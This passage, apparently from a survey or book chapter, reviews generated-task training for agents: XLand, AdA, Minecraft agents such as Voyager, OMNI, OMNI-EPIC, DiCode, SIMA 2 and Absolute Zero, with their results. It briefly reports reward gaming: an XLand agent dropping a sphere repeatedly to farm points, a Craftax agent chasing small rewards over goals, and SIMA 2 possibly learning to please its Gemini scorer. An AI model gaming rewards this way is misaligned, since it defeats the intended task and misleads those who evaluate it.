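DeepMind had generated goals and levels together before ATLAS, and on a much larger scale. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain and the players' goals and picks the opponents. They wanted to train a single agent that could play almost any game in this world without having practised it. In 2023 DeepMind introduced AdA, an agent for a new version of XLand in which the rules also vary and the player may have to discover them by experiment.

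### How an XLand task is built

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

Each world is a walled rectangle of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between them. The generator fits the tiles together so that players can move around, then places the players and objects. A 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. To find layouts that were hard to navigate, Stooke and colleagues used a process similar to minimal criterion coevolution. They repeatedly altered existing worlds while an agent learned to find an object in them, and kept a world only if the agent succeeded at least once but fewer than 50 times in 100 attempts.

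The game gives each player a goal made from four relations: near, on, see and hold. Each relation is either true or false at any moment. "Near", for example, is true when two things are no more than a metre apart. A goal joins relations with "and" to form an option, and can join several options with "or". A player earns one point for every time step in which all the relations in at least one option are true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900.

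Take a goal with two options:

- I am holding a purple sphere **and** I am near a yellow sphere.
- I am near a yellow sphere **and** I see my opponent **and** my opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

Here is how a player with this goal might gain and lose points:

| Situation | First option | Second option | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player picks up the purple sphere, far from the yellow one | False | False | 0 |
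| It carries the purple sphere to the yellow one | True | False | 1 |
| It drops the purple sphere as the opponent comes into view, empty-handed | False | True | 1 |
| The opponent grabs the yellow sphere | False | False | 0 |

The simulator can check these relations exactly, so nobody has to write a separate verifier for each generated game. A correct verifier can still reward odd behaviour. In a hand-designed task called Stop Rolling, the agent earns points while a sphere on a slope is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. One agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting points as it fell.

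Co-players are either other trained agents or simple programs that act at random or stand still. Each player receives only its own goal. Hide-and-seek needs just one relation per player, since the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

### What people fixed

| Part of the task | Fixed by people | Varied between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Types of tile, floor colours | Size and layout |
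| Objects | Cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, in black, purple or yellow | Starting positions |
| Players | Up to three, with identical bodies and controls | Starting positions, gadgets, and which programs control the co-players |
| Gadgets | One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three | Which gadget each player gets |
| Goals | The four relations, "not", "and" and "or" | Which relations, objects and players a goal combines |

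Slabs never appear in goals. The other objects, together with the players and floors, form 212 basic statements, such as "the black cube is near the yellow sphere". With three options of three statements each, the number of possible two-player games exceeds 10³⁷.

Combining statements at random, however, almost never produces a game in which the players' goals conflict completely. Stooke and colleagues therefore wrote a search procedure that edits a game's goals until they conflict to a chosen degree.

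### Filtering tasks with evolving thresholds

Many of the generated tasks are too easy or too hard for a particular agent to learn from. XLand's remedy is dynamic task generation, which tries out each proposed task before using it for training. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control program that acts at random. The task must then pass three tests:

1. The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has room to improve.
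2. The agent usually beats the random program by a set margin, so it already has some idea of what to do.
3. The random program scores badly, so success depends on deliberate action.

Stooke and colleagues illustrate the tests with a set of example thresholds. The agent must never score above 450, it must beat the random program by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, and the random program must average less than 5. Four invented tasks show how this filter would work:

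| Random program's average | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | All above 310 | Reject, because random actions are enough |
| 0 | All 0 | Reject, because the agent cannot learn from it yet |
| 0 | Between 40 and 300 | Accept |
| 0 | Between 500 and 800 | Reject, because the agent already does well |

Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and clearly better overall, a copy of it replaced the weaker agent. The copy kept the stronger agent's network and thresholds, with random changes to some settings. People still designed the tests, as in POET, but selection adjusted how strict they were.

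The mixture of training tasks changed considerably as a result, in ways the researchers had not programmed. From the third generation onwards, the filter picked stronger co-players, more competitive games, games with fewer options, and starting situations in which more relations had to change before the agent could score.

### Five generations and a change of objective

Stooke and colleagues trained five successive populations of agents, called generations. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first four billion steps learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, so each generation trained with stronger co-players than the last.

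XLand's ordinary scoring gives agents a reason not to explore. An agent cannot see its score, so once it has found a rewarding arrangement, it might unknowingly lose points by touching anything. For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for achieving its goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again. The scheme resembles the game between Alice and Bob, with one agent playing both roles in turn. It taught agents to score at least once in a wide range of games, but not to keep scoring.

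After the second generation, the researchers switched to the ordinary reward and began selecting agents by how well they scored instead of by how many tasks they could score on. So people interrupted the automatic process partway through the five generations to change what the system was optimising, which it could not do itself.

### Results on held-out games

The test set had 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The training generator rejected any world or game that was in the test set, as well as any game that differed from a test game only in the colours of its objects.

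| Measure | After generation two | After generation five |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Tenth-percentile normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

Participation is the share of tasks on which the agent scores at least one point out of a possible 900, which makes it a lenient measure. The agent scored nothing on the remaining 5% of tasks. Nearly all of these required it to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and one contained an object that a software fault had put out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that people could not have solved them either, so by this measure the agent had done as well as the test set allowed.

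The normalised score is the agent's score on a game divided by the best score the researchers could obtain from a fixed collection of earlier agents. If that best score is 400 points and the new agent reaches 328, its normalised score is 82%. A tenth-percentile score of 82% means the agent did at least that well on about 90% of games.

Percentiles measure broad competence better than an average would. Games that offer far more points than others would dominate an average, and an average could also hide complete failure on a small group of games. Stooke and colleagues ignored percentiles above the median when they compared agents, so a specialist that excelled at 40% of games and failed at the rest would rank poorly.

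A normalised score does not measure how close an agent is to perfect play. The median of 112% means only that the final agent outscored the earlier ones on at least half of the games. High scores may also partly reflect weak earlier agents. The final agent scored highest on competitive games and on games with complicated goals, which may be where the earlier agents had the most room to improve. The percentiles also do not measure ability on games from outside XLand's generator.

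Hide-and-seek, which the researchers had kept out of training, showed progress more directly. They saved 13 copies of the final agent as it learned and had them play one another. The later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking. The copies had never trained against each other, so they must have picked up the relevant skills in other games.

### What the training method contributed

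Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method in a set-up similar to the third generation, training each agent for 20 billion steps. Replacing the evolving population with a simple set of eight agents lowered the best agent's tenth-percentile score by about 20%. Also removing a specially designed part of the network lowered it by roughly another 30%. This part estimates how rewarding each option in a goal would be and lets the agent switch to the best one, so it gives the agent the designers' knowledge of how goals are structured. Removing dynamic task generation caused the largest drop, about 65%.

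To test whether starting a new generation helped, DeepMind kept training the fourth generation for as long as the fifth trained. The fifth still did better on average, and its best agent did better than the fourth's. Starting a new generation therefore helped, but new tasks may not have been the reason, because the fifth generation also had fresh networks, a good teacher and an additional strong co-player.

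### Games designed by people

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would normally produce. The final agent averaged 585 of the possible 900 points but never scored on six of the tasks. Some failures can be traced to the training worlds, which never contained a pit without a way out. When a hand-designed world did, the agent fell in and stayed there. In another task, the co-player followed the agent everywhere. The agent could have led it to the target floor but never tried to.

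The agent also had some surprising successes. In one world, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may simply move things around when it has not found a solution, and they do not insist that it planned this.

The agent could also learn some unfamiliar tasks quickly. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, it initially averaged 39% of the maximum score, and about 30 minutes of further training on each task raised this to 77%. New agents given the same amount of training averaged 9% and usually scored zero. After its further training, the XLand agent could reliably lead its follower to the target floor in an easy version of that task. XLand had therefore given it skills that made new games easier to learn, as hide-and-seek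 had done to a lesser degree for OpenAI's agents.

### AdA and rules that must be discovered

The 2021 agent had to recognise what its goal required, but the world always worked the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules, each with a condition and a list of products. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two are near each other. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the player.

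To build a task for one player, the generator works backwards from a goal:

1. Pick a goal, such as holding a black cube.
2. Add a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order to produce the objects the goal needs.
3. Place the ingredients for the start of the chain in the world, along with up to ten irrelevant objects.
4. Add dead-end rules that use up objects and may make the task impossible.
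5. Decide which parts of the rules to hide.

Bauer and colleagues estimate that this procedure can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Goals became simpler, since each is now a single relation or its negation, and much of the difficulty now comes from how the world works rather than from the goal.

An agent cannot know hidden rules in advance, so it gets several attempts, or trials, at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network doesn't change during the test, so it has to learn by remembering what it has tried.

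One test task requires a black cube, but none exists at the start. The player can create one by bringing the right two objects together, but the wrong combination destroys objects it needs. When AdA has only one or two trials, it tries different combinations and sometimes reaches a dead end. Given more trials, it uses its memory of earlier ones to repeat what worked more efficiently. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator.

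### AdA against human players

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people would remember a task they had already played, each person played every test task only once, with between one and eight trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. This supports the claim that AdA adapts to a new task about as fast as people do. The players complained of delays in the controls that may have lowered their scores, so the result doesn't show that AdA plays better. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps before the test, so the result doesn't mean that it needs as little experience overall as people do.

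AdA beat the human players on some tasks that required very precise handling of objects, but people solved a task called Spacer Tool that AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together, but each disappears if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Situations like this are extremely rare in the generator's output. AdA still failed after Bauer and colleagues showed it a successful human attempt, which had helped on some other tasks. They concluded that the task was probably too different from anything in its training.

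A person can find this solution by drawing on a lifetime of using one object to move another. AdA had only its generated tasks to learn from, and even 10⁴⁰ possible tasks gave it too little practice at this.

### Number, selection and variety

AdA's designers ran three experiments that help to separate the effects of having more tasks, better-chosen tasks and more varied ones.

DeepMind compared choosing AdA's training tasks at random with two selection methods. One was a filter similar to XLand's, with a program that does nothing as the control. The other was prioritised level replay, adapted to favour tasks that AdA still handled unpredictably on its last trial. Both did far better than random choice, and replay did best when AdA had many trials. Both methods started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones, although neither measured complexity directly.

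In both XLand and AdA, agents learned much less from the same generator without a way to select tasks, so a rich set of tasks was not enough by itself. This qualifies a popular reading of XLand. Frans took the main lesson to be that a richer, denser and larger set of tasks is enough to produce agents that generalise, and called the population training "a side point". AdA supports Frans's view of population training, since it used neither evolving populations nor the special reward of XLand's first two generations.

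To test the effect of the number of tasks, Bauer and colleagues trained agents with two network sizes on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At both network sizes, agents did better with the larger pool, particularly on tasks that were harder for them, and the larger network benefited more. Agents could therefore still gain from additional tasks when the pool already held hundreds of millions.

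The experiment on variety kept the number of tasks roughly constant. One set of agents trained on thousands of different terrains, and the other trained in a single empty room with thousands of different arrangements of objects. Both used the same kinds of goals and rules. With varied terrain, performance kept improving with network size up to the largest network tested, which had 75 million parameters in its main component. In the empty room, a network with 57 million did worse than one with 42 million.

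This suggests that a larger learner brings no benefit when tasks are too simple, however many there are. As Bauer and colleagues point out, the two sets of agents learned from different teachers, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the experience with mazes, where an agent stopped improving long before the generator ran out of layouts.

### Whether the growth would have continued

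XLand is the strongest evidence from this period that generated tasks can produce broad ability. One agent learned to play thousands of unfamiliar games drawn from a vast set, and a later agent, AdA, could work out hidden rules within minutes. Neither project tested whether an agent's abilities could keep growing.

Stooke and colleagues describe their method as only "potentially open-ended", limited by the environment and the agent's network. They stopped after the fifth generation, so nobody knows whether more generations would have added much. AdA was also still improving when its training ended after about five weeks, including a week to train its teacher. However, progress had slowed in all of the related runs, which used networks of various sizes.

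Results from AdA also cast some doubt on how much new generations can add. Bauer and colleagues found that using a trained agent to teach a new one of the same design greatly improved performance, even when total training stayed the same. They suspect that a network learns unhelpful behaviour early in training and that a fresh one avoids it. Some of the gain from XLand's generations may therefore have come from restarting the learner rather than from better tasks. A second restart helped AdA less than the first, so the gains from restarting seem to shrink with each repetition.

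The amount of computation required was another limit. Frans thought XLand looked "awfully expensive to compute". Each of its agents ran on eight of Google's specialised chips at about 50,000 steps a second, so the 120 billion or more steps of the fifth generation would have taken roughly four weeks. When Bauer and colleagues held total computation constant, a medium-sized version of AdA did better than the largest.

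XLand's task space became much richer between 2021 and 2023, but only because researchers added production rules. They took the idea from Alchemy, an earlier benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of an invented chemistry.

DeepMind also tested these agents only inside XLand. The hand-designed tasks, the extra training and the comparison with people all used the same simulator and controls. Bauer and colleagues suggest that agents like AdA might one day be a starting point for controlling things in the real world, but they report no experiment that tests this.

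Later researchers kept some of the ideas without the computationally demanding 3D world. XLand-Minigrid, one of the environments in which Rutherford and colleagues tested learnability sampling, varies the rules of tasks in a simple grid world. DeepMind's later agent for 3D games, SIMA 2, starts from a language model, so it has knowledge from human writing that AdA lacked.

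## Minecraft, and language models that choose or write tasks, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, researchers began using language models to supply training tasks, because these models have learned from human writing what people find useful or interesting and the order in which they usually do things. The models can choose among tasks, propose new ones, or write the code that defines them. Much of this work used Minecraft or simpler games modelled on it.

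### Why Minecraft became the test case

In Minecraft, players dig up a world made of blocks and turn what they find into tools, weapons and buildings. A program generates the terrain, so every new world is different. The game has no storyline or compulsory goal. Many players treat killing a monster called the Ender Dragon as winning, but they can keep playing afterwards.

Progress in Minecraft depends on using simpler tools to get the materials for better ones. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone but not iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, and diamonds require an iron one. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) counts ten milestones on the way to a first diamond and fourteen more on the way to the dragon, including a trip to another dimension, the Nether, for materials. An agent that acts at random may chop some wood, but it has almost no chance of completing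 the whole sequence.

The game also has a finite list of items and recipes, so an agent that measures its progress by new items will eventually run out of items to find, even though players can build an endless variety of structures.

People have also written down how to advance through Minecraft's technology tree. *MineDojo* (2022), a software framework for training Minecraft agents, combined thousands of tasks described in ordinary language with a collection of YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about the game. An agent that draws on such material, or on a language model trained on similar text, doesn't have to discover for itself that mining iron requires at least a stone pickaxe.

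### Voyager

At Nvidia and several universities, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set an agent's tasks, carry them out and check the results. Voyager doesn't look at the screen or press keys. GPT-4 writes short programs that control the player through Mineflayer, a software library with commands for actions such as mining a block. Voyager repeats five steps:

1. **Propose a task.** GPT-4 receives an instruction to discover as many different things as possible, a description of the player's inventory, health and surroundings, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It suggests a next task that should not be too hard.
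2. **Write a program.** GPT-4 writes code for the task. Its prompt includes the five most relevant programs from a library of earlier successes.
3. **Run and repair it.** The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 uses any error messages and progress reports to revise it. In one case it tried to craft an "acacia axe", got an error because the game has no such item, and made a wooden axe instead.
4. **Check the result.** A separate GPT-4 prompt compares the player's state with the task, decides whether the program succeeded, and suggests a correction if it did not. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asks for a different task.
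5. **Store the skill.** A successful program joins the library, where later programs can reuse it.

Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It also progressed to more advanced tools much faster than AutoGPT, a general-purpose program that splits a goal into smaller ones. The table gives the average number of rounds each system needed. Every system had three runs, and all three succeeded except where noted.

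| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run |

The order of the tasks mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's curriculum with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%, which would leave about four. Many of the random tasks were probably impossible with what the player had at the time. A curriculum designed by hand also did worse than GPT-4's, partly because it ignored the player's current situation. Removing the check in step 4 cut the number of items by 73%.

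Voyager did not change GPT-4's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. It stored everything it learned in the library and the record of past tasks. In a test in a new world, the player started with nothing and had to obtain four items, including a compass and a diamond pickaxe, with three attempts at each. GPT-4 split each task into steps. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, usually in about 20 rounds. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but needed between 26 and 36 rounds. The stored skills therefore saved time, but GPT-4 could already do nearly everything in the test without them.

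GPT-4 could also propose sensible tasks because it already knew Minecraft from the internet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their curriculum relies on this knowledge, which was imperfect. GPT-4 sometimes asked for items that the game did not then contain, such as a copper sword. Voyager's steady progress through Minecraft's technology tree is therefore mostly evidence that a language model can turn written knowledge into a good curriculum. It is much weaker evidence about what such a model would propose in a world that nobody had described.

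### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Later agents progressed further through Minecraft's technology tree. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play. It practised inside a neural network trained to simulate the game.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents based on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon in a new, randomly generated world on the Easy setting. They took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Like Voyager, they acted through Mineflayer, but they had no built-in curriculum or skill library. They divided up the work in the game's chat, kept shared notes and wrote 42 reusable helper functions.

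The dragon killed the agents 69 times. They took about 21 hours to work out that crystals on nearby pillars were restoring its health, even though guides to the game explain this. They then destroyed all ten crystals and won within about six hours.

People had set the goal, however, and the agents ran only 56 more programs after the win, although the session continued for about a day. Their instructions named killing the dragon as the only criterion of success, so the low number doesn't show that they were unable to find new challenges. But the run also offers no evidence of growth beyond the known tree.

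Agents do much worse when they have to play as people do. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models in a version of the game that kept running while they thought. With only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, no model completed any of 29 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which had won NetHack two months earlier, averaged 11.5 out of 100 on eight stages of the route to the dragon. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 30.3. The table shows how its scores changed when the game paused for it to think, and when it received text descriptions and simple commands instead of a screen and mouse.

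| Conditions for Claude Opus 5.5 | Eight stages, with supplies provided | Whole route, starting with nothing | 20 maps built by players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and mouse, game keeps running | 30.3 | 32.9 | 10.8 |
| Screen and mouse, game pauses | 38.4 | 40.8 | 5.4 |
| Text and commands, game keeps running | 51.2 | 48.7 | 28.4 |
| Text and commands, game pauses | 81.0 | 59.2 | 31.1 |

Each score is based on one run per task, so small differences may be due to chance, but changing the interface clearly helped more than removing the time pressure. The Gemini team's win therefore shows that agents can plan and write code well enough to finish the game, though they still have difficulty seeing and moving within it.

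Xie and colleagues also found the tree too narrow as a test, because it covers only gathering and crafting. They collected 70 maps that players had built by hand, with mazes, jumping courses and puzzles.

### OMNI: choosing tasks worth learning

Voyager's curriculum was tied to a game where the next step was obvious. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) asked more generally how to choose among a huge number of tasks when many are learnable but pointless. A household robot, for example, could keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways indefinitely.

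OMNI begins with a measure called learning progress, which tracks how quickly the solve rate is changing. It keeps two running averages of the solve rate, one that responds quickly to new results and one that responds slowly, and takes the difference between them. It ignores the sign, so a task that the agent is forgetting also counts. The actual method gives extra weight to changes at low solve rates, but leaving that out, four invented tasks show how the measure differs from learnability:

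| Task | Fast average | Slow average | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| Being forgotten | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Learning progress therefore avoids the coin-toss problem but doesn't solve the cutlery problem. OMNI adds a language model that receives a list of the tasks the agent does well and predicts which of the others a person would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

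Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft, after removing the need to eat and fight. They treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones.

If the agent were making equal progress on all 15 interesting tasks and all 90 boring ones, choosing tasks by progress alone would spend 14% of training on the interesting ones. Adding the filter would raise that to more than 99%, provided the language model labeled every task correctly.

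Agents trained with OMNI outperformed agents that practised random tasks or chose tasks by learning progress alone, in Crafter and two other simulated environments. In Crafter, however, the researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting and filled the rest of the list with distractions. The Crafter result therefore shows that a language model can recognise what the researchers consider trivial, which is useful, but not that it can recognise a valuable skill nobody has thought of.

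### OMNI-EPIC: writing tasks as code

In Crafter, OMNI chose tasks from a list that people had written. *OMNI-EPIC* instead has a language model write each task as a computer program, including the scene, the movement of objects and the rule for giving rewards. The learner is a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. It can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing.

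The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have solved or failed, and it creates each new task as follows:

1. A language model reads a group of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one in words.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code for PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. Another prompt compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting.
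4. An agent trains on the task, starting from a copy of an agent that solved a similar one.
5. A separate piece of generated code decides whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, the language model may revise the task, for example by simplifying the scene, before the system records a failure.

One run began with a bridge that had gaps, followed by a bridge with moving segments. After agents had solved both, the language model proposed a bridge with gaps and moving segments, and an agent solved that too. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include the box.

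The most impressive variety came from a run of 200 iterations in which the researchers trained no agents and assumed that every task could be solved. The language model began with tasks about kicking balls into goals and went on to write tasks about delivering objects, crossing moving platforms and operating levers. This shows that it can write varied tasks for a long time, but not that the tasks suit a learner or that an agent could solve them.

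The researchers also made five much shorter runs in which agents did train. In the one they describe in detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected another as uninteresting. To track progress, the researchers extended POET's ANNECS count by requiring that a language model also judge each counted task interesting. The count was still rising when the runs ended, and it rose faster than in versions without the archive or without the instruction to seek interesting tasks.

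That comparison is partly circular, because OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to choose interesting tasks and the count rewards tasks that a language model finds interesting. The generated code that checks whether a task was completed was also unreliable. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, their judgments matched the code's result only 72.7% of the time, so some of the tasks counted as solved may not have been.

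As in POET, each task had its own specialist agent, and the researchers did not test whether any agent became more capable in general. In principle, a language model that writes code could describe any world a computer can simulate, but here it was limited to one simulator and one simple robot.

### Dreaming in Code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* used generated code to train a single agent and tested it on held-out levels. Its system, DiCode, trains the agent to play Craftax, a fast game that resembles Minecraft, with a series of increasingly dangerous underground floors. The agent must gather food, make tools and armour, and fight monsters in a world that is different every time.

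The language model, Qwen3-235B, writes new levels by modifying old ones. DiCode first picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variations, if any, are all still too hard for it. Among qualifying levels, it favours those with high learnability. Qwen receives a description of the parent and the agent's results on both the parent and the real game. The model then describes a new level in words and writes the code for it.

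Besides changing the layout of the terrain, this code can give the agent better equipment at the start, weaken its enemies, change the conditions for entering a new floor, or set a specific goal. To teach the agent to make iron armour, one early level placed the necessary resources and workstations nearby. When the agent became good at it, Qwen wrote a version without that help. Later levels added more monsters, and eventually one set the goal of reaching the second floor.

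DiCode also needed a bonus for completing each level's goal, which it set to at least twice the agent's average score in the real game. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for simple actions such as eating, and without the bonus the agent collected these and ignored the goal. Qwen then could not tell whether a level was too hard or the agent was not attempting it.

The agent spent 20% of its training in the real game and the rest on new levels and old ones selected by level replay. The researchers compared it with agents that trained only on ordinary Craftax worlds. All the agents used the same kind of network and trained for 2 billion steps, with eight runs per method. The table shows results in 1,024 unfamiliar Craftax worlds.

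| Measure | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the second floor | 32% | 9% |
| Makes a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

DiCode's average score was 17% higher than the next best, which came from ordinary training with no curriculum. Level replay, learnability sampling and domain randomisation did no better. These methods could only choose among random Craftax worlds, and changing the terrain does not make a late-game fight any easier to practise. Qwen could start the agent closer to the fight or make the enemy weaker.

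The researchers then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller Qwen model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest Qwen model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Qwen sets goals but cannot change the levels | 42.82 |
| Qwen sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

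Without feedback, Qwen could still write new levels, but training on them worked no better than ordinary training. Choosing parent levels at random changed the average only slightly, but success in the late fights fell to 0.6% against gnome warriors and 0.1% against archers. To teach those fights, Qwen apparently had to build on levels that the agent was ready to move on from.

This is better evidence than OMNI-EPIC's, because a single agent improved on a test that the language model did not write or grade. But the zeros in the results table may be partly due to the amount of training. Cornelisse's Craftax agent reached the game's sixth level after ten times as many steps. DiCode may therefore have sped up the learning of skills that longer training would eventually have produced.

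DiCode also has a fixed goal, because every level it generates is preparation for Craftax. Once an agent has mastered that game, the system has no further goal. Qwen can rearrange and adjust what Craftax contains, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot invent entirely new mechanics. People wrote the game, the starting levels and the software Qwen uses to modify the game, and they would have to write a new version of that software for each new game.

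### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent designed to work without game-specific software. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, so it can in principle play any 3D game. It is based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model.

Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data came from recordings of human players, and contractors suggested most of the tasks for a later stage of reinforcement learning. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. After training, SIMA 2 came close to human players on these tasks. DeepMind had kept Minecraft out of the gameplay training, but SIMA 2 could still complete 26 of 50 types of task there.

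To let the agent improve itself, DeepMind added two more Gemini models. One sets a task that the agent can probably achieve, based on the current situation. The other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. DeepMind wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

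DeepMind tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that it had also excluded from the earlier training. The first experiment used a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries, opening menus and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

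These gains are large, but Gemini scored the agent both in training and in the final measurement, so the agent may have learned partly to do what Gemini rates highly. Because the list of tasks was fixed, the experiment tested learning from automatic scores, not the invention of tasks.

A second ASKA experiment did let Gemini set the tasks. DeepMind told Gemini to focus on skills that help a player progress, and Gemini could see which of these the agent was bad at. The agent struggled with crafting because ASKA's menu was unlike those in the training games, but it eventually learned to use the menu. People then guided the trained agent through the game, one instruction at a time. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This result is more convincing because progress in the game doesn't depend on Gemini's scores, but a shelter is still an early achievement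 in a game about building a village.

DeepMind also replaced the game with a world model, Genie 3, which generates a scene from a description and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most held-out tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

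Practice in one kind of generated world therefore helped in another, although nearly all the tasks involved finding something and going to it. *SIMA 2* suggests that such an agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", but its experiments did not run long enough to test that. The agent also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks, which would limit how difficult its challenges could become. The verifier matters even more here than in ASKA, because Genie 3 produces pictures and keeps no inventory or list of completed goals that a program could check. The measured gains thus depend entirely on Gemini's judgement of the videos.

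## Language models that write and solve their own problems

SIMA 2 still needed a game or a generated world to practise in. In 2025, several groups tried a simpler setup in which one language model writes problems as text or code, and the same model or a copy of it solves them. These systems start from little or no outside data, and the problem writer's reward depends mainly on how often the solver succeeds. This resembles the game between Alice and Bob, except that Alice proved each task was possible by doing it first. A language model can easily write a question that has no answer, or attach a wrong answer to a good question.

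### One round of the loop

The details vary, but a full round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A program checks that each problem is valid, or at least correctly formatted, and discards the rest.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times.
4. The verifier marks the attempts, and a formula converts the solve rate p into the proposer's reward for that problem.
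5. The training algorithm updates both roles, the proposer according to the rewards its problems earned and the solver according to its marks.

As in Alice's game, the proposer stops earning a reward for problems that the solver has mastered, so it has to write harder ones. AlphaZero improved under similar pressure, but the rules of chess determine who has won. Here the fourth step needs another source of correct answers, and the two best-known systems get them in very different ways.

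### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve problems about short Python programs. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding one of the three produces one of three kinds of task. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, with the input [1, 2, 3] and the output 12:

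| Kind of task | What the solver receives | What it must produce | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3] | The output, 12 | Compares the two outputs |
| Abduction | The program and 12 | Any input that gives 12, such as [6] | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Some pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that fits them | Runs the new program on pairs the solver has not seen |

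Python also supplies the correct answers. For deduction and abduction, the model writes only a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model can therefore set problems it cannot yet solve. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.

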